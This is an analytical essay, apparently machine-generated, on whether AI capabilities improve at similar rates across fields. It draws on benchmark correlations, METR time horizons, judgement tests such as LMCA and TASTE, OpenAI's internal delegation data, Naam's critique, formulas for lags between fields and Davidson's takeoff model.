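Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's results in one category are therefore a good guide to its rank in another.

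Scores in two fields can be perfectly correlated even when AI is improving much faster in one than in the other. Suppose that three successive models score 20%, 50% and 80% in one field and 20%, 23% and 26% in another. Scores rise in equal steps within each field, so the correlation is 1 and a single factor explains all the variation, even though AI is improving ten times as fast in the first field.

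Release dates make high correlations even less informative. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test, so scores on different benchmarks tend to correlate when the models span many years. Epoch AI warns that this affects its results. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would better test whether strength in one field goes with strength in another.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software, but its method scales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether AI has improved faster in mathematics than in software over several years. They can still reveal a sudden jump in one field, or show that one company's models have become relatively better at it.

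Changes in the rate of progress offer some better evidence of a common cause. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up since 2023 in four measures and found it in three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The speed-up seems to have come with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Evidently, one training method can speed up progress in several fields at once. But the fourth measure did not speed up, and the three results are not fully independent because the ECI includes some of the benchmarks in the mathematics index.

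### The version that survives

The evidence that fields improve at similar rates is strongest for short written tasks, where the MIT survey found similar gains in success rates across most job families, at least the larger ones. The evidence for longer digital work supports only a looser claim, that time horizons in software, contest mathematics, science questions and computer use have grown at rates within a factor of about three of each other.

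That does not justify using one doubling time for every kind of work, or assuming that AI improves as fast in physical work and in fields without benchmarks. If the contingent explanation is right, the similar rates seen so far will last only while developers keep investing in each field. A forecast for a field therefore needs that field's own yearly gain in success, measured on the same kind of test as the fields it is compared with.

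## Checking the results against judgement and everyday work

Software, contest mathematics and science questions mostly have answers that someone can check, and AI has improved quickly in all three. Much professional work has no such answers. A scientist who picks a research question may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice, and even then colleagues may disagree. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes AI's gains in coding and mathematics to training that rewards successful attempts, and notes that this method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. AI may therefore be less capable in work that depends on judgement, and may also be improving more slowly there.

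### METR's tests of judgement

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which found software horizons doubling every 3.6 months, also included tasks with no checkable answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar."

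These two findings are hard to reconcile, and news accounts differ on what they mean. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes both that no model cleared the bar and that Opus 5.5 was borderline above it. The findings may differ because the bar marks a competent proposal, while METR's staff want a better one before they build and run it. Either way, models got better at designing evaluations within a year, but METR still had no AI design that it wanted to use.

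A count of zero useful designs is weak evidence of how far AI is from human researchers unless we know how often the researchers' own proposals succeed. Suppose METR would use one in ten of the evaluations that an experienced researcher proposed. Twenty AI designs of the same quality would then all fail about 12% of the time. A pass-or-fail verdict also leaves out any improvement below the passing standard, so the change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is better evidence of progress than the zero.

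In another of METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR used LMCA in its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

According to Epoch AI, LMCA contains 560 short texts that each defend a position in a field such as decision theory, philosophy or AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts may never agree on whether the positions are right, but they can judge whether an objection is a good one. They rated each argument on seven dimensions, including how central it is to the position, how strong it is, whether it is correct and how good it is overall. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100.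 A score of 100 means the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the experts', and a score of about zero means the two are unrelated.

Experts do not agree perfectly with each other, so a model cannot realistically score 100. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and LMCA uses their agreement to estimate the highest realistic score at about 85. The experts gave 2,140 ratings in all, so more than half of the arguments have only one. When a model disagrees with a single expert, the expert may be wrong. A model that gave every argument two points too many could also still get full marks, so LMCA measures whether a model can tell better arguments from worse ones, but not whether it can tell when an argument is good enough.

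METR's evaluations of individual models show a similar contrast between checkable and open-ended work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

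### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can recognise promising research. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that people would agree on 77%, while random guessing would give 50%. A model that recognised the better proposal in a fifth of the pairs and guessed the rest would score 60%, according to the correction for guessing that METR uses for multiple-choice questions. By the same correction, people would recognise the better proposal in just over half of the pairs.

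In November, Sarah Wang (2026) tested newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near 50% and one below it. With 92 pairs, the standard error of each score is about 5 percentage points, so a drop from 60% to 50% could be luck, especially since 60% was the best of several scores. The 17-point gap between the best model and people is much harder to explain as luck.

TASTE is therefore better evidence that models' performance is low than that it is improving slowly. If models had improved at this task as fast as on METR's software tasks, a score of 60% in August would have risen to only about 64% by November, and 92 pairs are too few to detect such a small rise. The newer models' scores show no sign of progress, but three months is too short to measure a rate of improvement.

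### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Records of ordinary work avoid the artificial conditions of a test. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which measures how its own researchers use AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results, in which a delegated task counts as a success if the agent completed it without anyone stepping in.

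| Estimated time for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Yearly gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.8 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.2 |

The last column gives the rise over seven months in the measure used above for METR's software tasks (1.67 a year) and the MIT survey (0.41 a year). By that measure, agents improved at least as fast on OpenAI's everyday research work as models did on METR's tasks.

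However, the researchers changed what they delegated during those months, so better models may account for only part of the rise. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Suppose that researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and that the share of checks rose from 20% to 60%. The overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents did not improve. Researchers who come to trust an agent may instead hand over harder problems, and its success rate would then rise more slowly than its ability.

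The difference between these two kinds of task is not the same as the difference between checkable and open-ended work. Agents usually failed to write inference code, even though a program can test whether it runs correctly and fast. Something other than a lack of judgement, such as the difficulty of working with large and unfamiliar software, must explain some of AI's trouble with ordinary work.

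Agents also do little of the work that depends most on judgement. Long Yue reports on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that, in OpenAI's earlier data from January to August, agents' output grew in every category of research activity, but deciding what to do and whether to continue remained a very small part of it. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) states that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition includes no success rate, and a month later agents were still failing at about two thirds of the tasks that take four to eight hours.

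### Naam's criticism of the benchmark trends

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks these data discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons based on METR's benchmark, all at 80% success. For the same models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027*, an influential scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, are more than 100 times as long.

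Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predict. The proposed explanation is that evaluators who score work mechanically have to choose clear-cut tasks, which leaves out the messiness of real work, even in computer science. If Naam is right about both the size of the gap and its growth, forecasts based on METR's trend put the automation of research much too early.

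Faisal gives the internal horizons in this comparison as about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's benchmark figures are time horizons converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured directly. The highest is 26.7 hours at 80% success, for the best models on 1 September. METR's own November result is a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success, which implies about 8 hours at 80%, given the typical slope on METR's tasks. Eight hours is still 30 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so the gap remains large when the measured horizon replaces the converted one, but Naam's most extreme ratios no longer hold.

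### Whether the two horizons are comparable

The two published rows of OpenAI's data are enough for a rough check. The calculation below uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks and draws METR's logistic curve through their success rates.

| Success rate | Internal horizon in March | Internal horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
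| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October figure at 80% matches the one Faisal reports. At 50%, OpenAI's internal horizon is one-eighteenth of METR's 40 hours, a smaller gap than at 80%.

Much of this gap may come from how the two groups measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project, while an estimate for an OpenAI researcher presumably describes someone who already knows it. When Kwa and colleagues timed both kinds of people on the same five problems, the newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long. A task that takes an insider 2.2 hours would then take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours. At 50% success, the difference in context explains the whole gap if newcomers take 18 times as long, but if they take 5 times as long, the benchmark horizon is still three to four times the internal one. The same adjustment at 80% success leaves a gap of 1.6 to 6 times. Five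 problems are a very small basis for such a large correction, but without it Naam's ratios cannot be read as the error in METR's chart.

Task selection probably explains part of what remains. METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and scored by programs. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. OpenAI's researchers delegated whatever they needed done, perhaps including tasks with vague instructions or missing files. They also had a reason not to delegate tasks they expected an agent to fail, and omitting those tasks would make the internal horizon too long.

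The criteria for success differ as well. A program marks METR's tasks against fixed criteria, but a researcher may step in because the goal has changed or because explaining it again would take too long. That would count as a failure by the agent. An agent that finishes without help can also be wrongly counted as successful when its work is poor. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" in interviews, according to The Rundown AI.

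Failures unrelated to task length shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible as stated, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall, because 0.80/0.85 ≈ 0.94. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the 80% horizon would then be a fifth as long as it would be if every task were possible, and the 50% horizon would be two-thirds as long. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon, however good the agent.

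Naam's figures also fall in a range where horizons are unstable. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If the same is true of research tasks at OpenAI, a slight change in the success rate could move an 80% horizon from 5 minutes to 25.

The choice between 50% and 80% matters even more for the growth of the internal horizon. In the rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The 80% horizon lies far below the shortest tasks in the two rows, so its estimate depends on the shape of the curve. Still, we would expect this pattern if agents were getting better at long tasks while a steady share of tasks failed for reasons unrelated to their length.

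Faisal reports that Naam's gap roughly tripled between June and October. If the internal horizon did not shrink, the benchmark side of the comparison must have doubled about every two and a half months. METR measured slower growth, so some of the widening comes from the forecasts rather than from slow progress at work.

Naam's practical point holds despite these objections. A manager at OpenAI in October could not give an agent an afternoon's work and expect it to finish, and anyone who took METR's chart to mean otherwise would have been badly misled. METR warns against that reading, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The argument for slower progress is much weaker, because success on tasks of a given length rose quickly in OpenAI's data.

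### A growing gap or a delay

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. METR's judgement tests did not surprise Kapoor, who told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and that much more work was needed.

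The best argument for a growing gap is the way developers train models. If they can reward success directly in mathematics but not in choosing a research question, each round of training should widen the gap. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to check. If progress sped up only on work that is easier to check, that would produce the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

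The opposing view is that open-ended work follows the same trend with a delay. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on cleaner ones. Opus 5.5's better designs for evaluations also fit this view, as do the interviews at OpenAI. Researchers there said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are a few remarks from people who work on the product, and most of the value of an insight that an agent "helped" generate may come from the person who recognised it.

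Part of the disagreement may be about whether to measure the gap as a difference in hours or as a lag in months. Suppose that AI has a horizon of 40 hours in verifiable work and 2.5 hours in open-ended work, and that both double every four months. Open-ended work is then four doublings, or 16 months, behind. Four months later the horizons are 80 hours and 5 hours. The difference has grown from 37.5 hours to 75, but the lag is still 16 months.

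### Telling a lower level from a slower rate

A single round of testing can't settle the dispute, because today's scores would be the same whether AI is improving quickly or slowly at open-ended work. Suppose that AI succeeds at 80% of verifiable tasks and 20% of open-ended ones. If it improves at open-ended tasks at the rate measured on METR's software tasks, it will reach 80% in about 20 months. At the rate in the MIT survey, it will take almost seven years. After one year, the success rate on open-ended tasks would be about 57% at the faster rate and 27% at the slower one. A test with 50 varied tasks could distinguish between these fairly reliably, provided that the tasks and the standard stayed the same.

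It is difficult to keep the standard the same when people do the grading, because experts may come to expect more as models improve. To reduce this problem, testers can keep the old models' outputs and have the same experts grade old and new work together, without knowing which is which. They should also include work by people, so that the results show how far AI is from human performance.

OpenAI could answer the question for its own research with little new grading. It would need to give October's agents a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March, with the software and files as they were then. Because the tasks would be identical, any rise in the success rate would come from the agents and their tools. The present figures compare March's agents on March's tasks with October's agents on October's tasks.

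Anthropic's internal measure has a similar weakness. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The share can rise because Claude has become more capable or because staff have become more willing to let it try, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings used to calculate the share.

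The MIT survey and GDPval both followed several generations of models on work that people judged without an answer key. The odds of success rose more slowly in both than on METR's software tasks. This is some evidence that AI improves more slowly on such work, but the comparison is weak because their tasks and slopes differ from METR's. The instructions in both were also clear and complete, so they tested the quality of finished work more than the choice of what to do.

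LMCA comes closer to providing the evidence needed to settle the dispute. Its arguments and expert ratings stay fixed, so testers can run old and new models on the same material, and Epoch AI charts the scores from a public leaderboard. A steady rise towards 85 over several generations would be evidence that at least one kind of judgement improves along with coding and mathematics. It would not show whether models can come up with good arguments or research plans of their own. To test that, METR would have to repeat its evaluation-design task with each new generation. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

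## Calculating how far apart in time fields reach expert level

Testers who know AI's level and rate in two fields can estimate the lag between them. The estimate is simplest when time horizons double equally fast in both. Let h₁ be the horizon in the leading field, h₂ the horizon in the lagging field on the same date, and D the doubling time. The lagging field needs log₂(h₁/h₂) doublings to reach the leader's present horizon, so

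lag = D × log₂(h₁/h₂)

In early 2025, horizons in computer use were about 50 times shorter than in software. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, and at four months each,

lag = 4 × log₂(50) ≈ 23 months.

METR also estimated that computer use is about two years behind software, but it used the same data, so its estimate is not an independent check. Later results are a better check, and they show computer use reaching a horizon of 30 to 65 minutes at least a year and a half after software reached one hour. The lag is longer if the true horizon for computer use is nearer 30 minutes.

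Because the formula uses a logarithm, errors in the size of the gap have little effect on the lag. METR's range for the gap, 40-fold to 100-fold, gives lags of 21 to 27 months. The doubling time matters more, since the lag is proportional to it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which gives a lag of 20 to 30 months for a 50-fold gap. At the slower average pace since 2019, one doubling every 196 days, the lag would be three years.

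Apart from METR's two-year estimate, the lags in these examples are new calculations from published figures. The formula assumes that both rates stay equal and constant, that the task times in both fields come from equally skilled people, and that expert level requires the same horizon in both.

### Lags between job families

For the MIT survey, success rates are a better basis than horizons, because its curves are so flat. The lag is the gap in log-odds divided by the yearly gain. In the July results, the success rate was 69.0% in Installation, Maintenance and Repair and 49.8% in Legal, a gap of 0.81 in log-odds. Frontier models gained 0.41 a year, so

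0.81 / 0.41 ≈ 2.0 years.

Mertens and colleagues report that the success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to 70% over five quarters. These rounded figures imply a slower gain of 0.35 a year and a lag of 2.3 years. On either estimate, in about two years workers would accept AI's legal writing as often as they now accept its writing about repairs.

This lag is between the two most extreme of 22 families, and both have few ratings, with 600 in Legal and 920 in repair work. If all the ratings are independent, sampling error alone gives the lag a range of about 1.5 to 2.5 years. If the five answers to each scenario always succeed or fail together, the range is 0.8 to 3.1 years.

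Six occupational families have more than 5,000 ratings each. Their success rates range from 55.6%, in both computing and business, to 64.9% among healthcare practitioners, a gap that corresponds to a lag of just under a year. In the occupations that the survey measured well, AI's written work therefore reaches a given success rate at much closer dates than the two-year figure suggests.

### When the rates differ

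When two fields improve at different rates, the lag between them depends on the level at which they are compared. The table below shows how far computer use would lag behind software in reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and one working year (2,000 hours). Software starts with a horizon of 40 hours, which is 50 times longer than the 48 minutes for computer use.

| Doubling time in software | Doubling time in computer use | Lag at one working month | Lag at one working year |
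|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 23 months | 23 months |
| 4 months | 5 months | 30 months | 34 months |
| 4 months | 20 months | 12 years | 17 years |
| 2 months | 2 months | 11 months | 11 months |

If the computer-use horizon doubles every three months and the software horizon every four, computer use gains one doubling a year on software and would need 5.6 years to close a 50-fold gap. By then, the software horizon would be roughly 2,500 working years. Computer use would have passed any plausible expert level long before that, about a year after software did. The gap in horizons can therefore persist for years even though the lag in reaching expert level is short and shrinking.

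If a field's horizon doubles every 20 months, its gap with software grows more than fivefold each year. METR measured such a slow rate only for Tesla's driving system, but lags that long have happened before. METR notes that computers became superhuman at chess in 1997 and at Go only in 2016, although both are board games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

The estimates for computer use are too rough to show whether its gap with software is slowly closing or widening, so they don't show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

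If every doubling time halves, so does every lag. Halving the doubling time only after software reaches expert level would also halve the lag, because computer use would still have 5.6 doublings to go and the lag is the time they take. The lag would be 11 months if expert-level AI programmers accelerated AI research and horizons then doubled every two months, but almost four years if progress slowed to one doubling every eight months. The lag therefore depends on the lagging field's future rate of progress, which nobody has measured.

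### When expert level requires more in one field

Even if AI's horizon is the same in two fields and grows at the same rate in both, AI can reach expert level later in the field where expert work takes longer. In the MIT survey, the average task takes a person 1.3 hours in healthcare support and 21.3 hours in architecture and engineering. If expert level means a horizon as long as the field's average task, AI needs a horizon 16 times as long in architecture and engineering as in healthcare support. That is four more doublings, which take 16 months at four months each.

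Let L₁ and L₂ be the horizons that expert level requires in the leading and lagging fields. With equal doubling times, the full formula is

lag = D × [log₂(h₁/h₂) + log₂(L₂/L₁)]

The lag is smaller when expert tasks in the lagging field take less time. If expert computer use required a horizon of 8 hours and expert software work required one of 160 hours, the second term would subtract 17 months, reducing the lag from 23 months to about 5.

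The wait also depends on how reliable the system must be. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, an AI system's 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, so an employer who needs 99% reliability would wait about two and a half years longer than one who can accept 50%. A programmer with good automated tests might accept the lower rate because the tests catch many of the failures, but a payroll office probably could not.

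The date at which a field reaches expert level depends heavily on the tasks chosen, as computer use already shows. AI has passed people on the two-minute tasks of the original OSWorld but remains far below them on much longer ones. *OSWorld 2.0* breaks down some models' results by task length, and none of those models completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes.

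The MIT survey has no human baseline, and adding one could reverse the order in which two fields reach expert level. For example, raters might accept 80% of human work in law, because lawyers are strict, and 95% in repair. At the survey's rate of improvement, AI's acceptance rate would then take 3.4 years to rise from 49.8% to 80% in law, and 5.2 years to rise from 69.0% to 95% in repair. AI would match lawyers almost two years before mechanics, even though its acceptance rate is now much lower in law.

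### How long one field takes to cross the human range

Professionals in the same field differ widely in skill, so AI passes the weakest of them well before the best. If the time between the two is long, AI can start to overtake people in a second field before it has passed the best in the first.

Mercor has measured such a crossing for one kind of accounting work. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor gave 12 licensed accountants four scenarios about closing a company's books at the end of the month. They had to search the company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Barton calls the accountants junior, though they averaged about five and a half years' experience. Their scores ranged from 0% to about 90% and averaged about 37%.

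| Model | Released | Score on the accountants' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Spring 2024 | Near 0% |
| o3 | Spring 2025 | Just above the accountants' average |
| GPT-5 | Summer 2025 | About 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | By October 2026 | 100% on all 20 attempts |

AI went from the bottom of the human range to above the top in between 15 and 29 months. Most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours, while Opus 5 finished each of its attempts in under ten minutes.

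Twelve people are too few to establish an accurate average, but the models improved so fast that this hardly affects the date they passed it. The people who wrote the tasks had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. GPT-5 passed 55% only a few months after o3 passed the actual average.

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. Mercor simplified them from a benchmark it designed to make models fail. They contain hidden traps that build on one another, so an accountant who overlooked one number could get a very low score. Such scoring can turn a modest gain in reliability into a steep rise in scores. The accountants also worked without colleagues or knowledge of the company, and the tasks left out dealing with clients. The crossing would probably take longer for the whole job.

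Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells such tasks. Barton argues that benchmarks are moving towards work too large for one person to do. A finding that models have mastered the simpler tasks helps support the case for harder ones.

Models do much worse on the full benchmark. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, each with its own accounts and files. The average task requires seven or eight files and is graded on about 14 points. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 56.4% of the points. No model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. Better tools alone are unlikely to close the gap quickly, because Benchek and colleagues traced most of the failures they examined to faulty reasoning, and a harness built for accounting raised scores by only 1.2 percentage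 points on average.

Accounting therefore has no single crossing date. Benchek and colleagues note that GPT-4 averaged 85.1% on four accounting certification exams in 2023. Models surpassed the average accountant on Mercor's simplified tasks in 2025, but in mid-2026 they still could not do the full tasks reliably. The dates for this one occupation are at least three years apart, longer than most of the lags between fields calculated above.

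Earlier crossings were often much slower. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that computers took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for the same progress in Go. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that AI took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at recognizing images in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The chess and Go measurements cover a much wider range of skill than Mercor's group of licensed professionals, so part of the difference comes from where each measurement starts and ends.

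If a crossing takes longer than the lag between two fields, the crossings overlap. Suppose AI takes two years to cross each field and the last field is two years behind the first. When AI passes the best professionals in the first field, it is just reaching the weakest in the last and is partway through all the fields in between. The overlap would be much greater at the MIT survey's rate, because a job family would take over five years to go from 50% acceptance to 90%, more than twice the lag between law and repair work.

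### Davidson's distance between partial and full automation

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) forecasts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human work and AI that can do all of it. This forecast depends on an assumption about how far apart in time AI becomes able to do different tasks. The report counts only cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate, meaning that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them.

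Davidson measures the distance between these points in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. The best guess is that AI able to do every task requires 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20%, or four orders of magnitude. Anything from one to eight seemed plausible. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, then

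4 / 0.5 = 8 years.

A fuller version of the model, which includes more of the obstacles to investment and research, gives about 12 years. That falls to about five years when the model includes AI automating part of the research, because each newly automated task speeds up work on the rest. Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

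The evidence for the distance was thin. Scores on language benchmarks suggested that AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute to solve some of them as to solve others. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a distance of only about 100 times. Davidson also thought the practical difficulty of automating part of a job would shorten the distance, because AI that can readily take over part of a job may be close to being able to do all of it.

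The median of about three years therefore depends on a guess about how much harder the last tasks are than the first, so it is not an independent estimate of staggering. Measured lags could eventually replace that guess. A lag of 23 months corresponds to about two orders of magnitude of effective compute if effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, and to about one if it grows by half an order of magnitude a year. Both figures are below Davidson's best guess of four, but they cover only the gap between software and computer use, and the gap may be much larger for harder fields.

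### A gradual passage or nearly all at once

A lag of about two years can be interpreted in two opposite ways. One is that people meet expert-level AI in one field after another and can learn from the early cases. Mertens and colleagues similarly say that the steady progress in their survey gives workers, firms and governments several years to adapt.

This reading holds only if the lags last until AI reaches expert level in the later fields. They would shrink if AI's success in software sped up progress everywhere else, as it does in Davidson's model. People also have to be able to learn something useful about the later cases from the early ones. Software companies can test AI's code automatically, for example, so their experience may be of little help to a hospital.

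People also need enough time to act on the warning. Mertens and colleagues doubt that workers can protect themselves by moving to written tasks that AI currently does less well, because AI is improving at those too. A law degree in the United States takes three years, so someone who retrained for a field in which AI was two years behind could finish after AI had caught up.

On the other reading, two years is so short that the fields reach expert level nearly together. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is too steep to ski down. This reading holds only if institutions respond more slowly than AI moves from field to field. A company that can reorganise within a year could do so twice during a two-year lag, but a profession that has to retrain its members could not adapt that quickly.

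The claim that fields will reach expert level nearly together also requires that no large field improve much more slowly than the rest. The evidence for similar rates comes mainly from written and other digital work. If time horizons in some physical trades doubled only every 20 months, those trades could reach expert level more than a decade after software. "Nearly together" would then fairly describe office work but not the whole economy.

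Occupations may also share a skill that AI masters late. METR expects the date of full automation to depend on progress in the last skills AI acquires. Suppose AI reaches expert level at legal drafting in 2026 and at financial analysis in 2028, but lawyers and analysts both need a kind of judgement that it acquires only in 2030. AI would then reach expert level in both occupations in 2030, even though tests of drafting and analysis had shown a two-year gap.
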